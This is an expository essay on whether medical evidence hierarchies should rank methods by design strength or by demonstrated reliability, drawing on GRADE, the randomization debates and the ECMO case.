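# How evidence hierarchies should rank methods: by strength of design or by demonstrated reliability

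## What evidence hierarchies are and what they rank

An evidence hierarchy ranks research methods by how much trust their results deserve. Hierarchies are used most in medicine, where guideline panels, regulators and textbook writers consult them to decide which studies should count for more in recommending a treatment. Nearly all medical hierarchies put randomized trials, which assign people to treatment or comparison groups by chance, above observational studies, which compare groups that formed by choice or circumstance. A rival proposal is to rank methods by how often their results have turned out to be right.

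A hypothetical doctor is deciding whether to add a drug for a 68-year-old man who has had a heart attack. In the only randomized trial, 98 of the 1,000 people who got the drug died within two years, compared with 100 of the 1,000 who did not. In an observational study of 60,000 medical records, 40 of every 1,000 people who took the drug died within two years, compared with 100 of every 1,000 who did not. Judged by the trial, the drug has almost no effect, but judged by the records, it prevents more than half of the deaths. Howick and Mebius, two defenders of randomization quoted in Jerkert's *On the Meaning of Medical Evidence Hierarchies* (2021), think it reasonable to side with the trial in such a conflict. Whether the doctor should do so depends on what it means to rank trials higher and on the reasons for ranking them that way.

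### The methods in the ranking

A case report describes a single patient, and a case series describes several who all had the same treatment, so neither offers a comparison. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who have a disease and people who do not, then look back to see which of them had the treatment or exposure. In a cohort study, researchers follow treated and untreated people to see what happens to each group. The doctor's study of medical records is a cohort study. In a randomized trial, the researchers decide by chance who gets the treatment. A systematic review gathers all the studies of a question by stated rules, and a meta-analysis pools their results, in the simplest form by taking a weighted average.

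The standing worry about observational studies is confounding, a difference between the groups, other than the treatment, that affects the outcome. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example. Several case-control studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer, and the risk rose with the amount people drank. Smoking explained the link, because smokers drank more coffee and the heaviest smokers drank the most. In the doctor's case, physicians may have given the drug mainly to fitter patients, who would have lived longer without it. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences but not for unrecorded ones. Random assignment is meant to deal with both.

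A study has internal validity when its findings about the people it studied are free of systematic error, and external validity when those findings hold for other people or in other settings. A faultless trial in 50-year-olds could still mislead a doctor whose patient is 85. According to Stegenga (2013), in *Down with the Hierarchies*, hierarchies usually rank methods by internal validity, specifically for questions about whether a treatment works.

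### From the Canadian Task Force to GRADE

Blunt, in *The Pyramid Schema* (2022, since revised), traces the inspiration for evidence hierarchies to Archie Cochrane's 1972 book *Effectiveness and Efficiency*. He credits the first recognisably modern hierarchy to the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination in 1979. The task force was reviewing what doctors could do to prevent 78 conditions, and it needed one way of weighing studies for all of them. It put randomized trials in tier I, cohort studies, case-control studies and comparisons between times or places in tier II, and clinical experience, descriptive studies and expert committees' opinions in tier III. A later version, the *Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care levels of evidence* (2001), makes an exception for dramatic results from uncontrolled studies, which it places in the lower part of level II.

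David Sackett, who co-wrote the 1979 report, applied the idea more narrowly in 1986, in rules of evidence for recommending drugs against blood clots. Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in 1992 and aimed to base medical practice on clinical studies, had no hierarchy of its own until Gordon Guyatt and colleagues published one in 1995. It covered only trials and observational studies, and its grades depended partly on whether the studies agreed with one another.

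The levels that the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine issued in 1998 went further. The movement had previously ranked only clinical studies against each other, but the Oxford levels added expert opinion and reasoning from physiology at the bottom, so that trials outranked every other source of medical knowledge. The Oxford table that Stegenga prints has ten levels, with a poor trial on the same level as a single cohort study. The 2011 revision has five, with randomized trials and observational studies with dramatic effects both on the second level.

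By 2020 Blunt had found 195 distinct hierarchies. Most rank trials above observational studies and observational studies above everything else, with additions that reflect their makers' preferences. Students usually first see the ranking as a pyramid. Martin Mellish, who wrote an online course for medical students in Brooklyn, drew the first known pyramid in the winter of 1996–97, in about 20 minutes, using Microsoft Paint. He told Blunt that the course was never meant as a theoretically defensible framework for judging studies.

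### How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation, dates from 2004 and is now the most widely used system for rating medical evidence. More than 100 organizations say they rely on it. Its hierarchy ranks only two types of study. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low, and raters then move it up or down a scale of high, moderate, low and very low. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* defines high certainty as being very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate.

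The GRADE working group's *GRADE Book* is due to completely replace the 2013 handbook as the official guidance by the end of 2026. Separately, Guyatt and other GRADE methodologists published Core GRADE in 2025, a series of seven *BMJ* papers that reduces the method to its essentials. The working group has not formally endorsed it. The starting levels are the same in both, and the rating below follows the Core GRADE rules.

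The panel first decides which claim to rate. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lets it use either no effect or the minimal important difference (the smallest change that patients would regard as important) as the threshold. Suppose the panel advising the doctor sets that difference at 10 deaths per 1,000. In the trial, the relative risk (the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it) is 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.28. Without the drug, 100 people in 1,000 die, so the estimated effect is 2 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 25 fewer to 28 more. Since 2 is less than 10, the panel rates the claim that the drug makes little or no difference to deaths. It then goes through the five reasons for rating down.

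| Reason for rating down | What the panel finds in the trial | Level afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (Starting level) | Randomized trial | High |
| Risk of bias: flaws in design or conduct | Nobody could foresee the assignments, almost no patients dropped out, and a death is hard to misjudge | High |
| Inconsistency: studies that disagree | Only one trial, so nothing to compare | High |
| Indirectness: people or treatments unlike those in question | Patients aged 50 to 75, same drug and dose | High |
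| Publication bias: unfavourable studies left unpublished | No sign of missing trials | High |
| Imprecision: too wide an interval | Both an important benefit and an important harm remain possible | Low |

The evidence in the last row loses two levels because the interval crosses the panel's threshold in both directions. This rating depends on a value judgement as much as on data. Guyatt and colleagues illustrate this with real trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which together gave 29 fewer deaths per 1,000, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. A panel that counts 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference would rate this evidence down, but a panel that counts 5 as the smallest would not.

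Raters also use judgement in setting the final rating. According to the answers to users' questions on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page, it is a fundamental principle that a rating should match the raters' considered overall view. If a second deduction for imprecision would make the rating lower than seems right, they may make only one. GRADE is a way to discipline expert judgement and make it visible, and two careful panels can still reach different grades.

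Core GRADE users turn to observational studies when trials are missing or yield only low certainty, as here. The study of medical records starts at low certainty. If the panel finds no serious flaw in it, a large effect can raise its rating. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering one level up for a relative risk below 0.5 or above 2, and two levels for one below 0.2 or above 5, reasoning that confounding is unlikely to produce effects that large. The relative risk in the records is 0.40, so the study rises to moderate certainty and ranks above the trial.

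But if the panel suspects that physicians favoured fitter patients, and the records don't measure fitness, the study's rating drops to very low because of the risk of bias and no longer qualifies to be raised. A single judgement about confounding therefore determines which of the two ranks higher.

The doctor also needs to know that the trial, though imprecise, is hard to reconcile with a benefit as large as the one in the records, and the grades don't show this. The trial's low grade applies to the claim that the drug makes little or no difference. But the trial's interval extends only to 25 fewer deaths per 1,000, well short of the 60 fewer in the records.

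Observational evidence can also move up if the effect grows with the dose, although the coffee studies are a reason for caution. An older list, reproduced in *Guidance to Best Tools and Practices for Systematic Reviews*, includes another reason to move evidence up, which is that any remaining confounding would have made the effect look smaller than it is. Core GRADE drops this reason. GRADEpro's *GRADEing outcomes step-by-step*, the manual for the GRADE software, waives the low starting level for panels that use ROBINS-I, a detailed checklist for bias in non-randomized studies. These panels start from high and deduct for confounding. The final grade should be the same either way.

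For some questions, the order of methods hardly matters. A study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy found a bowel perforation rate of 0.85 per 1,000. The study had no comparison group, but Guyatt and colleagues count it as high-certainty evidence of harm because bowels almost never perforate by themselves in any given month.

### What "ranks higher" can mean

If an observational study can be rated above a trial, "higher" in GRADE cannot mean "always better". Jerkert distinguishes four possible meanings. We can picture all the studies done by each of two methods spread along the same line according to the strength of the evidence they give.

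On the strictest reading of a hierarchy, even the worst randomized trial gives stronger evidence than the best observational study. Some textbook advice sounds like this. For example, Sackett and colleagues told doctors to stop reading a study if they found it was not randomized and go on to the next article. Jerkert thinks this advice may be sensible for a doctor with a few minutes to spare but indefensible for a panel with months to review the evidence.

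Stegenga criticizes a reading of evidence hierarchies that he calls relative but categorical, on which a study by a higher-ranked method is necessarily more reliable than one by a lower-ranked method, other things being equal. He says he knows of nobody who defends an absolute reading, on which everything at the top is reliable and everything at the bottom is not. He thinks GRADE is still categorical, because the starting level depends only on the method and the later adjustments are limited. Jerkert finds the condition "other things being equal" problematic. Trials, unlike observational studies, usually have strict rules about whom they admit, so the two seldom differ in randomization alone. It is also hard to say what would have to be equal between a trial and reasoning about physiology.

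On a looser reading, trials are typically better, meaning that the median trial, or the most common sort of trial, gives stronger evidence than its observational counterpart. Jerkert thinks this reading fits GRADE best, while noting that the GRADE papers contain no commitment to it. This seems right, because GRADE's starting levels apply to every trial and every observational study, not just to good ones.

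The ranking may instead be about ideals, so that the best trial anyone could practicably run beats the best practicable observational study. A weaker version requires only that the trial be good enough, and Jerkert interprets Howick and Mebius's advice this way. Stegenga replies to rankings of ideals that "Ideal RCTs are a great idea, but some real RCTs are dreadful." Doctors have to use the real ones. The typical reading gives the doctor in the example a default in favour of the trial, which the particulars can overturn. The ideal reading gives the doctor no guidance until somebody has checked how close each study came to the ideal.

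A track record could test some of these readings much better than others. The typical reading is about studies in general, so a fair sample of past trials and observational studies, each checked against an answer that later became known, would test it directly. The always-better reading would be refuted if some identifiable class of observational studies had proved more accurate than some identifiable class of trials. A single case would not be enough, since a weak study can be right by luck. Testing the other-things-equal reading would take pairs of studies that asked the same question about the same sort of people and differed only in how those people came to be treated. Jerkert grants that researchers sometimes design cohort studies to resemble trials, so such pairs could be found.

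The ideal reading is the hardest to test. As Jerkert points out, a review of studies of mixed quality might find no difference between trials and observational studies without refuting the ideal reading, which makes no claim about mediocre studies. A review of only good studies could count against it, but only if someone had defined "good" beforehand. Without that definition, a defender can dismiss every trial that went wrong as a bad one.

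An evidence hierarchy can rank methods by strength of design, meaning what one can infer about their errors from how they are set up, before checking any results. It can also rank them by demonstrated reliability, meaning how often and how closely their results have matched answers that later became known.

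## The case for ranking by design

Defenders of the usual ranking can argue for it without checking how any trial turned out. Their argument has three premises:

- Random assignment makes the estimate of a treatment's effect unbiased, meaning that the estimate would be right on average if researchers could repeat the assignment many times.
- An estimate from any other design is unbiased only under assumptions that nobody can fully check.
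- A method that needs fewer assumptions of this kind deserves more trust.

On this argument, trials deserve more trust than observational studies because they rely on fewer assumptions. Unbiasedness is a mathematical result with a short proof, so the dispute has mostly been over how much it matters in a trial that researchers run only once. The step from fewer assumptions to more trust isn't mathematical, and it is the weaker part of the argument.

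### Why random assignment is unbiased

Suppose a study measures health by a score, and higher is better. Each patient has two potential outcomes: the score they would get with the treatment and the score they would get without it. The effect on that patient is the difference between the two, and the average treatment effect is the mean of these differences over everyone in the study. Maziarz points out in *Randomized experiments and causal inference* that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment at the same time. Researchers therefore have to estimate the average effect by subtracting the mean score of the untreated group from that of the treated group.

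If four patients would score 10, 8, 4 and 2 without treatment, and a treatment adds 2 points to each, the average effect is 2. A researcher who can treat only two of the patients can choose them in six ways.

| Untreated scores of the two patients chosen | What they score with treatment | What the other two score | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 and 8 | 12 and 10 | 4 and 2 | 8 |
| 10 and 4 | 12 and 6 | 8 and 2 | 4 |
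| 10 and 2 | 12 and 4 | 8 and 4 | 2 |
| 8 and 4 | 10 and 6 | 10 and 2 | 2 |
| 8 and 2 | 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 6 and 4 | 10 and 8 | −4 |

Only two of the six estimates are correct, and one makes a helpful treatment look harmful. But the six estimates average exactly 2, and each is equally likely if the researcher draws lots.

The same thing happens with any number of patients. If a researcher picks n people out of N by lot, each person has the same chance, n/N, of getting the treatment. Over all possible draws, everyone's treated score therefore counts equally often towards the treated group's mean, so that mean averages out to what the whole study would have scored if everybody had got the treatment. By the same reasoning, the untreated group's mean averages out to what everybody would have scored without it. The difference between these two numbers is the average treatment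 effect. (The proof takes for granted that one patient's score does not depend on who else gets the treatment, which would be false of many vaccines.)

If the patients decide for themselves instead, and the two healthiest choose the treatment, the estimate is 8, and it will be 8 every time they make the same choice. Adding patients doesn't correct this. With 1,000 patients, 250 of each kind, about 95% of random draws would give an estimate between 1.6 and 2.4, but if the healthier half chose the treatment, the estimate would still be 8.

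The researcher couldn't detect the error from her results. She sees scores of 12 and 10 with the treatment and 4 and 2 without it. She would see the same scores if the treatment added 8 points and the four patients would have scored 4, 2, 4 and 2 without it. To tell the two cases apart, she needs to know how the treated patients would have done untreated, which she can't observe. Adjusting for recorded characteristics still requires her to assume that, among people with the same records, those who took the treatment would otherwise have fared like those who didn't. Better records can make this assumption more believable, but they can't confirm it.

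Drawing lots can produce the same misleading split, but only one time in six, and the researcher knows the odds because she set them.

### Does one randomization balance the groups?

Worrall (2002), in *What Evidence in Evidence-Based Medicine?*, argues that randomization does not literally control for every confounder, known and unknown, as doctors often hear it does, because a trial is randomized only once and its groups may be unbalanced by chance. Randomization does make a large imbalance in any single factor improbable. But indefinitely many factors might affect the outcome, so for all anyone knows, at least one of them is probably badly unbalanced, and an imbalance in a factor nobody has thought of would go unnoticed.

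Fuller (2019), in *The Confounding Question of Confounding Causes in Randomized Trials*, calculates that if each of 14 independent causes has a 95% chance of ending up reasonably balanced between the groups, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 14, or 0.49. A real trial probably has more than 14 causes to balance, because dozens of genes can affect the kinds of outcome trials measure. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, also deny that randomization makes the groups equal in everything but the treatment.

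Fuller accepts Worrall's point about the odds but denies that it matters. In his thought experiment, people make a certain protein only if they have both a precursor and an enzyme, and the exposure being studied has no effect on whether they make it. Half of the exposed group have both substances, and the other half have neither. In the unexposed group, half have only the precursor and half have only the enzyme. Each substance is equally common in the two groups, yet half of the exposed people make the protein and none of the unexposed people do.

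In Fuller's other version, the exposure can stand in for the precursor. The groups are badly unbalanced, since 75% of the exposed group have the precursor, against 25% of the unexposed group. But 25% of each group have both the precursor and the enzyme, and the exposure does cause the extra protein in the exposed group. Balance on each separate factor is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a sound conclusion. The conclusion depends instead on how often people in each group would have had the outcome without the exposure. Those rates can differ between the groups, as long as they differ by less than the observed outcome rates do.

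The combined effect of all confounders on the difference between groups is a single quantity, and Maziarz explains how researchers can work out in advance how large chance is likely to make it. Exercise and processed food push blood glucose in opposite directions, and other things that nobody has thought of affect it too. Their combined influence already shows in how much glucose varies among untreated patients, which researchers can measure before a trial begins. If the standard deviation of glucose is σ and the groups have n₁ and n₂ patients, the standard error of the difference between the group means is σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average effect over repeated randomizations. With a standard deviation of 3 mmol/l and 200 patients in each group, it is 0.3 mmol/l, so about 95% of the time chance will move the estimate by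 less than 0.6 mmol/l. Listing more possible confounders gives no reason to change this figure, because the measured variation already includes their effect on glucose.

Senn (2026), in *Randomisation in Clinical Trials*, adds that the factors that might make one group differ from the other also make patients within each group differ among themselves. Statisticians can therefore use the variation within the groups to judge how large a difference chance could produce between them. He illustrates this with an asthma trial in which 71 patients took both of two treatments on different occasions, while 74 others took only one or the other. Someone who takes both treatments is a nearly perfect match for himself, with the same genes and the same life history up to the trial. Martinez and Teira (2024), in *Why Experimental Balance Is Still a Reason to Randomize*, report that the 95% confidence interval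 for the difference in lung function is 0.10 to 0.23 litres when the treatments are compared within the same patients, and 0.02 to 0.74 litres when they are compared between different patients. The comparison between different patients is still valid, but its interval is much wider, partly because it is much less well balanced.

Martinez and Teira think Worrall took his idea of balance from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, for whom a sound experiment compares two cases alike in every respect but one. Ronald Fisher, who built randomization into a theory of statistical inference in the 1920s, did not require this. On his approach, an imbalance makes the estimate less precise, and the width of the interval reflects the lost precision. Senn even says that if we knew the groups in a randomized trial were balanced on everything, the usual analysis would be wrong, because it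 allows for differences that would not exist.

These replies seem to succeed, though they give up the slogan that Worrall attacked. Randomization gives researchers known odds of unequal groups, but they should stop relying on those odds once they have seen how the draw came out. Senn compares this to betting that two dice will total ten. The chance is 1 in 12 before anyone rolls, but zero if the red die has already come up 2. Similarly, a researcher who can see that the two healthiest patients landed in the treated group should adjust for their health rather than report an effect of 8 and appeal to the long run.

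She could also have planned for it by pairing the two healthiest patients and the two sickest, then tossing a coin within each pair. That leaves four possible splits, with estimates of 4, 2, 2 and 0. They still average 2, but the estimates of 8 and −4 can no longer occur. Worrall mentions another remedy, checking the groups after the draw and randomizing again if they seem uneven, but Senn says this is usually impossible. Patients join most trials one at a time, so researchers prepare the randomization list before they know who the later patients will be.

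But if she knows how healthy the patients are, she could skip the coin toss, treat the patients who would score 10 and 2, and get the right answer every time. Northcott, in *How necessary are randomized controlled trials?*, argues that there is no reason to expect a hand-made split to be worse balanced on unknown factors than a random one. That may be so, but she can't assign odds to a hand-made split, so she has no sound way to work out how far the unknown factors might have moved her estimate. Martinez and Teira add that her split will satisfy only people who agree with her about which factors matter. A colleague who suspects another factor can always say that she chose the wrong patients. Drawing lots makes the estimate somewhat less precise but gives them both a result they can accept.

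### What the standard error leaves out

The doctor's medical records illustrate the value of known odds. If half of the 60,000 people took the drug, the conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 56 to 64 fewer deaths per 1,000, which looks far more precise than the trial's. But this interval allows only for chance in who died, and physicians may have preferred to give the drug to fitter patients. Adding more records would narrow the interval around 60 even if the true figure were far from 60. The trial's interval is wide partly because it allows for hidden differences in fitness.

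Even in a trial, the standard error covers only the patients who took part. Researchers don't pick those patients to be representative, and Senn warns that the uncertainty about what a treatment did in the trial grossly understates the uncertainty about what it will do elsewhere. The standard error also doesn't cover mistakes in how researchers carry out the trial, and trials have gone wrong in several ways that randomization would not have prevented.

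Allocation concealment means that whoever enrols patients can't foresee the next assignment. Worrall notes that a trial's eligibility rules always leave some room for interpretation. If a doctor knows that the next patient will get the new drug, he can decide that a frail patient doesn't quite qualify. The treated group then starts out healthier than the control group, even though the list of assignments was random.

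Blinding means keeping patients, doctors or both from knowing who got which treatment. Patients who know may report their symptoms differently, and doctors who know may judge the results differently, especially when the outcome is partly a matter of opinion. Worrall thinks the only conclusive argument for randomization is that it stops doctors from steering patients into a particular group. He adds that blinding is what prevents this steering, and that randomization is just one way to achieve it. Senn replies that no trial without randomization is credibly double-blind. He seems right about most drug trials, since doctors could guess the sequence of treatments if it followed any simpler rule.

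Dropout can bias the estimate even when random assignment has balanced the groups. Suppose the draw puts the patients who would score 10 and 2 without treatment into the treated group, which gives the correct estimate of 2. If the sicker one then leaves because of side effects, the researcher compares a treated score of 12 with an untreated mean of 6, and the estimate rises to 6. Northcott gives the example of a safe-sex programme for sex workers, where some of those assigned to it would leave rather than lose income. Those who left would probably not be typical of the group.

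Researchers also have to choose which outcome to measure. If they choose an insensitive one, they can miss a real benefit. If they measure 20 outcomes and report the most impressive, they will often find a benefit that isn't there, because the calculated odds of a chance finding apply to each outcome separately, not to the best of 20.

### Ideal trials and real ones

According to Cartwright (2011), an ideal trial can show deductively that the treatment caused the outcome in some of the people who got it, provided three conditions hold. A difference in probability must call for a causal explanation. Everything that affects the outcome, apart from the treatment and its consequences, must have the same distribution in both groups. And the outcome must be more probable in the treated group.

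Even that conclusion is only about the average effect. A treatment that added 6 points for each of two patients and took 2 points from each of the other two would also have an average effect of 2. The bigger difficulty is that no real trial is ideal. Randomization makes the distributions equal only on average over many draws, and failures of concealment, blinding or follow-up can make them unequal in ways that don't average out.

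Cartwright's *Are RCTs the gold standard?* (2007) argues that several other methods are deductive in the same sense as the ideal trial, because a positive result implies the causal conclusion if their assumptions hold. An observational study would qualify if its researchers had somehow measured and adjusted for every confounder. So defending the ranking requires comparing real trials with real alternatives and judging how far each is likely to depart from its assumptions.

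If a fifth of the patients drop out of a trial, the researchers have to assume something about how those patients fared, and they can check that assumption no better than a doctor studying patient records can check why people took the drug. A careful trial needs fewer such assumptions than a cohort study, but one that is badly wrong can do more damage than three that are slightly wrong. The number of assumptions therefore matters less than how wrong each could plausibly be and how much that would change the answer.

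### ECMO and parachutes

If plausibility matters most, some non-randomized comparisons should be good enough. The most debated case is extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine does the work of the lungs by removing a patient's blood, adding oxygen and returning it. Doctors developed it in the late 1970s for newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, a form of respiratory failure. The figures below come from Worrall, who thinks the trials were unnecessary.

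| Babies | How doctors decided on the treatment | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the trials | ECMO for recent patients, conventional treatment for earlier ones | Under 20% | Over 80% |
| First trial, reported in 1985 | A draw that increasingly favoured the more successful treatment | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Second trial, reported in 1989 | Conventional randomization until either group had four deaths | 0 of 9 | 4 of 10 |
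| After the second trial | ECMO for everyone | 1 of 20 | None treated |

Robert Bartlett and colleagues in Michigan already expected most of the babies on ECMO to live and most of the others to die. They ran the first trial because they thought other doctors would not believe them otherwise. As a compromise, they used a method called "randomized play the winner". They began with two balls in an urn, one for each treatment, and drew one to decide how to treat the first baby. If a baby survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and if it died, they added one for the other treatment.

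The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second got conventional treatment and died. By then three of the four balls were for ECMO, and the next eight babies all got it and survived, which made ECMO the winner under the trial's rules. The total of 11 in the table includes two more babies the team treated afterwards. Critics objected that a trial with one control patient proved very little, so another team ran the second trial. Some statisticians still thought the numbers were too small, and researchers in the UK began a third trial. Northcott reports that they stopped it early because too many babies in the control group were dying.

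Worrall and Northcott argue that the historical comparison was already strong enough. The Michigan doctors seem to have given ECMO to every baby with the condition, which leaves little room for selection bias. Death is not open to interpretation, newborns have no expectations about their treatment, and nobody has seriously suggested that the disease became milder just as ECMO arrived. If Worrall and Northcott are right, the trials assigned babies to conventional treatment only to satisfy a methodological rule, and some of those babies died as a result.

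But the second trial also gives a reason to doubt the historical figures. Its rules stopped it at the fourth death in either group. If conventional treatment had still been failing 80% of the time, the fourth death in that group would have come after about five babies on average. It took ten, and at that death rate the probability of it taking so many was only about 0.3%. The babies in the trial were evidently doing much better on conventional treatment than earlier ones had. Worrall notices that they did well and suggests that trial centres may give better care, which would help both groups equally. Better care would therefore not bias the trial's own comparison, but it would bias a comparison with earlier babies. Senn points out that researchers using historical controls can never match patients on when they were treated, however many other things they match.

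Against a death rate of 40%, cutting deaths to just under 20% is still a large benefit, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested, and less selection bias could account for it. The randomized evidence was not overwhelming either, because all four deaths in the second trial would have fallen in the conventional group about 5% of the time even if ECMO had made no difference. The case for ECMO by 1989 was good because several imperfect comparisons agreed. Randomization was probably not needed to show that ECMO saved lives, but a group of babies treated conventionally at the same time was needed to show how much the historical comparison had exaggerated the benefit.

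Parachutes are the standard example of a treatment that needs no trial. Nobody has randomised people to jump from a high-flying aeroplane with or without one, yet nobody doubts that they work. This judgement also rests on a historical comparison. People who fall from a great height without a parachute almost always die on impact, this has not changed over the years, and differences in fitness between jumpers could not explain why nearly all those with parachutes survive. These assumptions are not strictly proven, but they are about as safe as assumptions get.

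*Evidence in Medicine and Evidence-Based Medicine* (Worrall, 2007) lists penicillin for pneumonia and the removal of an inflamed appendix among the treatments that doctors accept although nobody has tested them in a randomized trial. Some people reply that only ethics prevents such trials, and that without them we have no real evidence. Worrall answers that the ethical objection itself depends on evidence. Giving sham surgery to people with acute appendicitis would be outrageous because we already have good reason to think that real surgery would save them.

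Most treatments are not like this. Doctors once routinely gave drugs such as flecainide to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to suffer a cardiac arrest. A randomized trial then found more deaths from cardiac arrest among the patients who got the drugs. Some patients die after a heart attack with or without treatment, so a doctor could prescribe such a drug for years without noticing the harm.

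In 1980 the statisticians Richard Doll and Richard Peto, whom Worrall quotes, suggested a rough boundary. They thought that selection of patients could not plausibly produce a tenfold difference in outcomes but could easily produce a twofold one, and that most of the important recent advances in treatment had been moderate improvements. The effect of parachutes is far more than tenfold. The historical comparison for ECMO showed about a fourfold difference in deaths, and the doctor's medical records show a 2.5-fold difference, uncomfortably close to what selection can easily produce. Estimating how far beyond a twofold difference selection can go requires knowing how large its effects have been in past studies, which no proof about random assignment can supply.

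## The case for ranking by track record

Comparing researchers' past results with answers that later became known is the direct way to learn how far selection has misled them. A ranking by track record would judge every method this way, including trials. Its main attraction is that a track record reflects every error that reached the results, whether it came from confounding, dropout or something nobody has thought of. Someone who checks results can count the errors without having to list the ways a study can go wrong and judge how serious each one is, as a defender of trials must.

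### What a record measures

Measuring a method's demonstrated reliability requires a set of questions that researchers have answered with it, the correct answers, and a measure of error. Finding the correct answers is a large problem in itself. The choice of measure can change which method looks better.

When the answers are numbers, such as deaths prevented per 1,000, the error is the estimate minus the true value. The average of a method's errors shows whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate, and their spread shows how far a single error is likely to be from that average. The proof about random assignment concerns only the average. In the earlier example with four patients, the six possible draws give errors of 6, 2, 0, 0, −2 and −6, which average zero. Their root mean square (the square root of the average squared error), which reflects both bias and spread, is about 3.7. A hypothetical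 method that always overstated the effect by 1 point would be biased, but its estimate would be closer to the truth than those from four of the six draws.

When testing whether a treatment works at all, a method can raise a false alarm by finding an effect that doesn't exist, or it can miss a real one. Suppose 20 of 100 treatments work, and a method finds an effect for 16 of those 20 and for 8 of the other 80. Its miss rate is 20%, its false-alarm rate is 10%, and it is right about 88 of the 100 treatments. That total is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who called every treatment useless without studying any would be right about 80.

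A doctor who reads that a treatment works wants to know how often such findings are true. In this example, 16 of the 24 positive findings are true, or 67%. If only 5% of the treatments worked, the same method, with the same error rates, would be right in only 30% of its positive findings. Two equally good methods can therefore have very different track records if researchers use one on promising treatments and the other on unlikely ones.

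Many results also come with a degree of confidence. A method is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the claims made with 80% confidence are true. It discriminates if true claims get more confidence than false ones. Someone who gave each of the 100 treatments a 20% chance of working would be perfectly calibrated, but this wouldn't help anyone choose between them. If they instead gave 60% to every treatment that works and 40% to the rest, they would discriminate perfectly but be badly calibrated, because all of the treatments at 60% would work. Researchers can check the calibration of 95% confidence intervals by counting how many contain the true value. Intervals that don't account for confounding, like the one from the doctor's medical records, would fail this check wherever confounding was large.

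### Rules of method as claims about the world

In the 1980s, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued generally for judging methods by their results, a position he called normative naturalism. He considered a rule of method to be a claim that some means serves some end. *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism* (Freedman, 2006) gives Laudan's example of Karl Popper's advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, which people add to a theory only to rescue it. Laudan thought the rule should read, "If you want very risky theories, avoid ad hoc hypotheses." In this form, whether the rule is true depends on what the world is like, so evidence can bear on it.

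Laudan's other examples of rules included testing causal hypotheses with controlled experiments and using blinding in experiments on people. The top of a medical hierarchy can be written as the same kind of rule, that if researchers want an accurate estimate of what a treatment does, they should rely on a randomized trial rather than an observational study.

Laudan proposed a principle, which philosophers call R1, for testing rules about method. Under R1, if one way of proceeding has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals have failed to, we should assume that following it is more likely to promote that aim in future. R1 suits a hierarchy because a method only has to do better than its rivals to rank above them.

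Laudan once favoured a different test, in which he checked theories of method against episodes from the history of science that he picked out by intuition (Sankey 2020, *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism*). He later rejected the whole approach. A medical hierarchy could pass such a test just because doctors already admire trials.

Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, objects that Laudan still needs intuitions, because he has to say what counts as success before he can look for methods that achieve it. The objection is fair against an account of science in general, since people disagree about what science is for. It matters less to the doctor, who wants to know how many deaths the drug will prevent and can call a method successful if its estimates are close to the actual number.

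Even in medicine, the aim isn't always accuracy. Munson and Roth (1994) used scientific medicine as the test case for Laudan's view in *Testing normative naturalism*. Munson (1981) had argued in *Why medicine cannot be a science* that medicine and science differ in their aims, their criteria of success and the principles that regulate them. If he is right, a rule that works well in science might work badly in medicine, and its track record would have to show success at medicine's own aim.

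Suppose a second method misses 1 of the 20 treatments that work but wrongly identifies 24 of the 80 that don't as effective. Compared with the method described above, it finds three more working treatments and recommends 16 more useless ones. If the treatments are cheap, safe drugs for a deadly disease, a doctor should probably prefer the second method, but if they are dangerous operations, she should prefer the first. Ranking the two methods therefore requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as knowing their track records.

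### Do successful methods deserve the credit?

Mayo and Miller (2008), in *The error statistical philosopher as normative naturalist*, agree with Laudan that methods need empirical appraisal, but they think his way of doing it is unreliable. Scientists use many methods at once, so they may follow a rule and arrive at a reliable theory without the rule having contributed. The historical record is also a very unrepresentative sample. Laudan claimed to have discredited two popular rules, the ban on ad hoc hypotheses and the demand that theories make successful surprising predictions. Mayo and Miller reply that if breaking these rules had produced bad theories, the record would contain little evidence of it, since scientists would have dropped most of those theories or strengthened them by other means.

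Confounding is a problem here too, because Laudan's evidence amounts to an observational study in which the method is the treatment and getting the right answer is the outcome. Researchers choose methods to suit their questions, and some questions are easier than others. The invented figures below show what could happen if researchers mostly used trials for small effects, which are hard to get right, and observational studies for large, obvious ones.

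| Questions | Trials that were right | Observational studies that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All | 75 of 100 (75%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

Trials do better than observational studies on easy questions and much better on hard ones, yet observational studies have the better overall record because a larger share of trials address hard questions. Comparing the methods on the same questions corrects for this, and several large reviews of medical studies have tried to do so.

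Mayo and Miller would say that even this is second best, because if we knew how a method prevents errors, we wouldn't need to count its successes. They propose that we have good evidence for a claim only to the extent that we have checked the ways it could be wrong, with procedures that would almost surely have revealed any error. For example, if a student passes many varied and searching logic exams, we can infer that she knows most of the material, because otherwise she would almost certainly have failed some of them. They recommend judging each method by how well it tests claims in this way.

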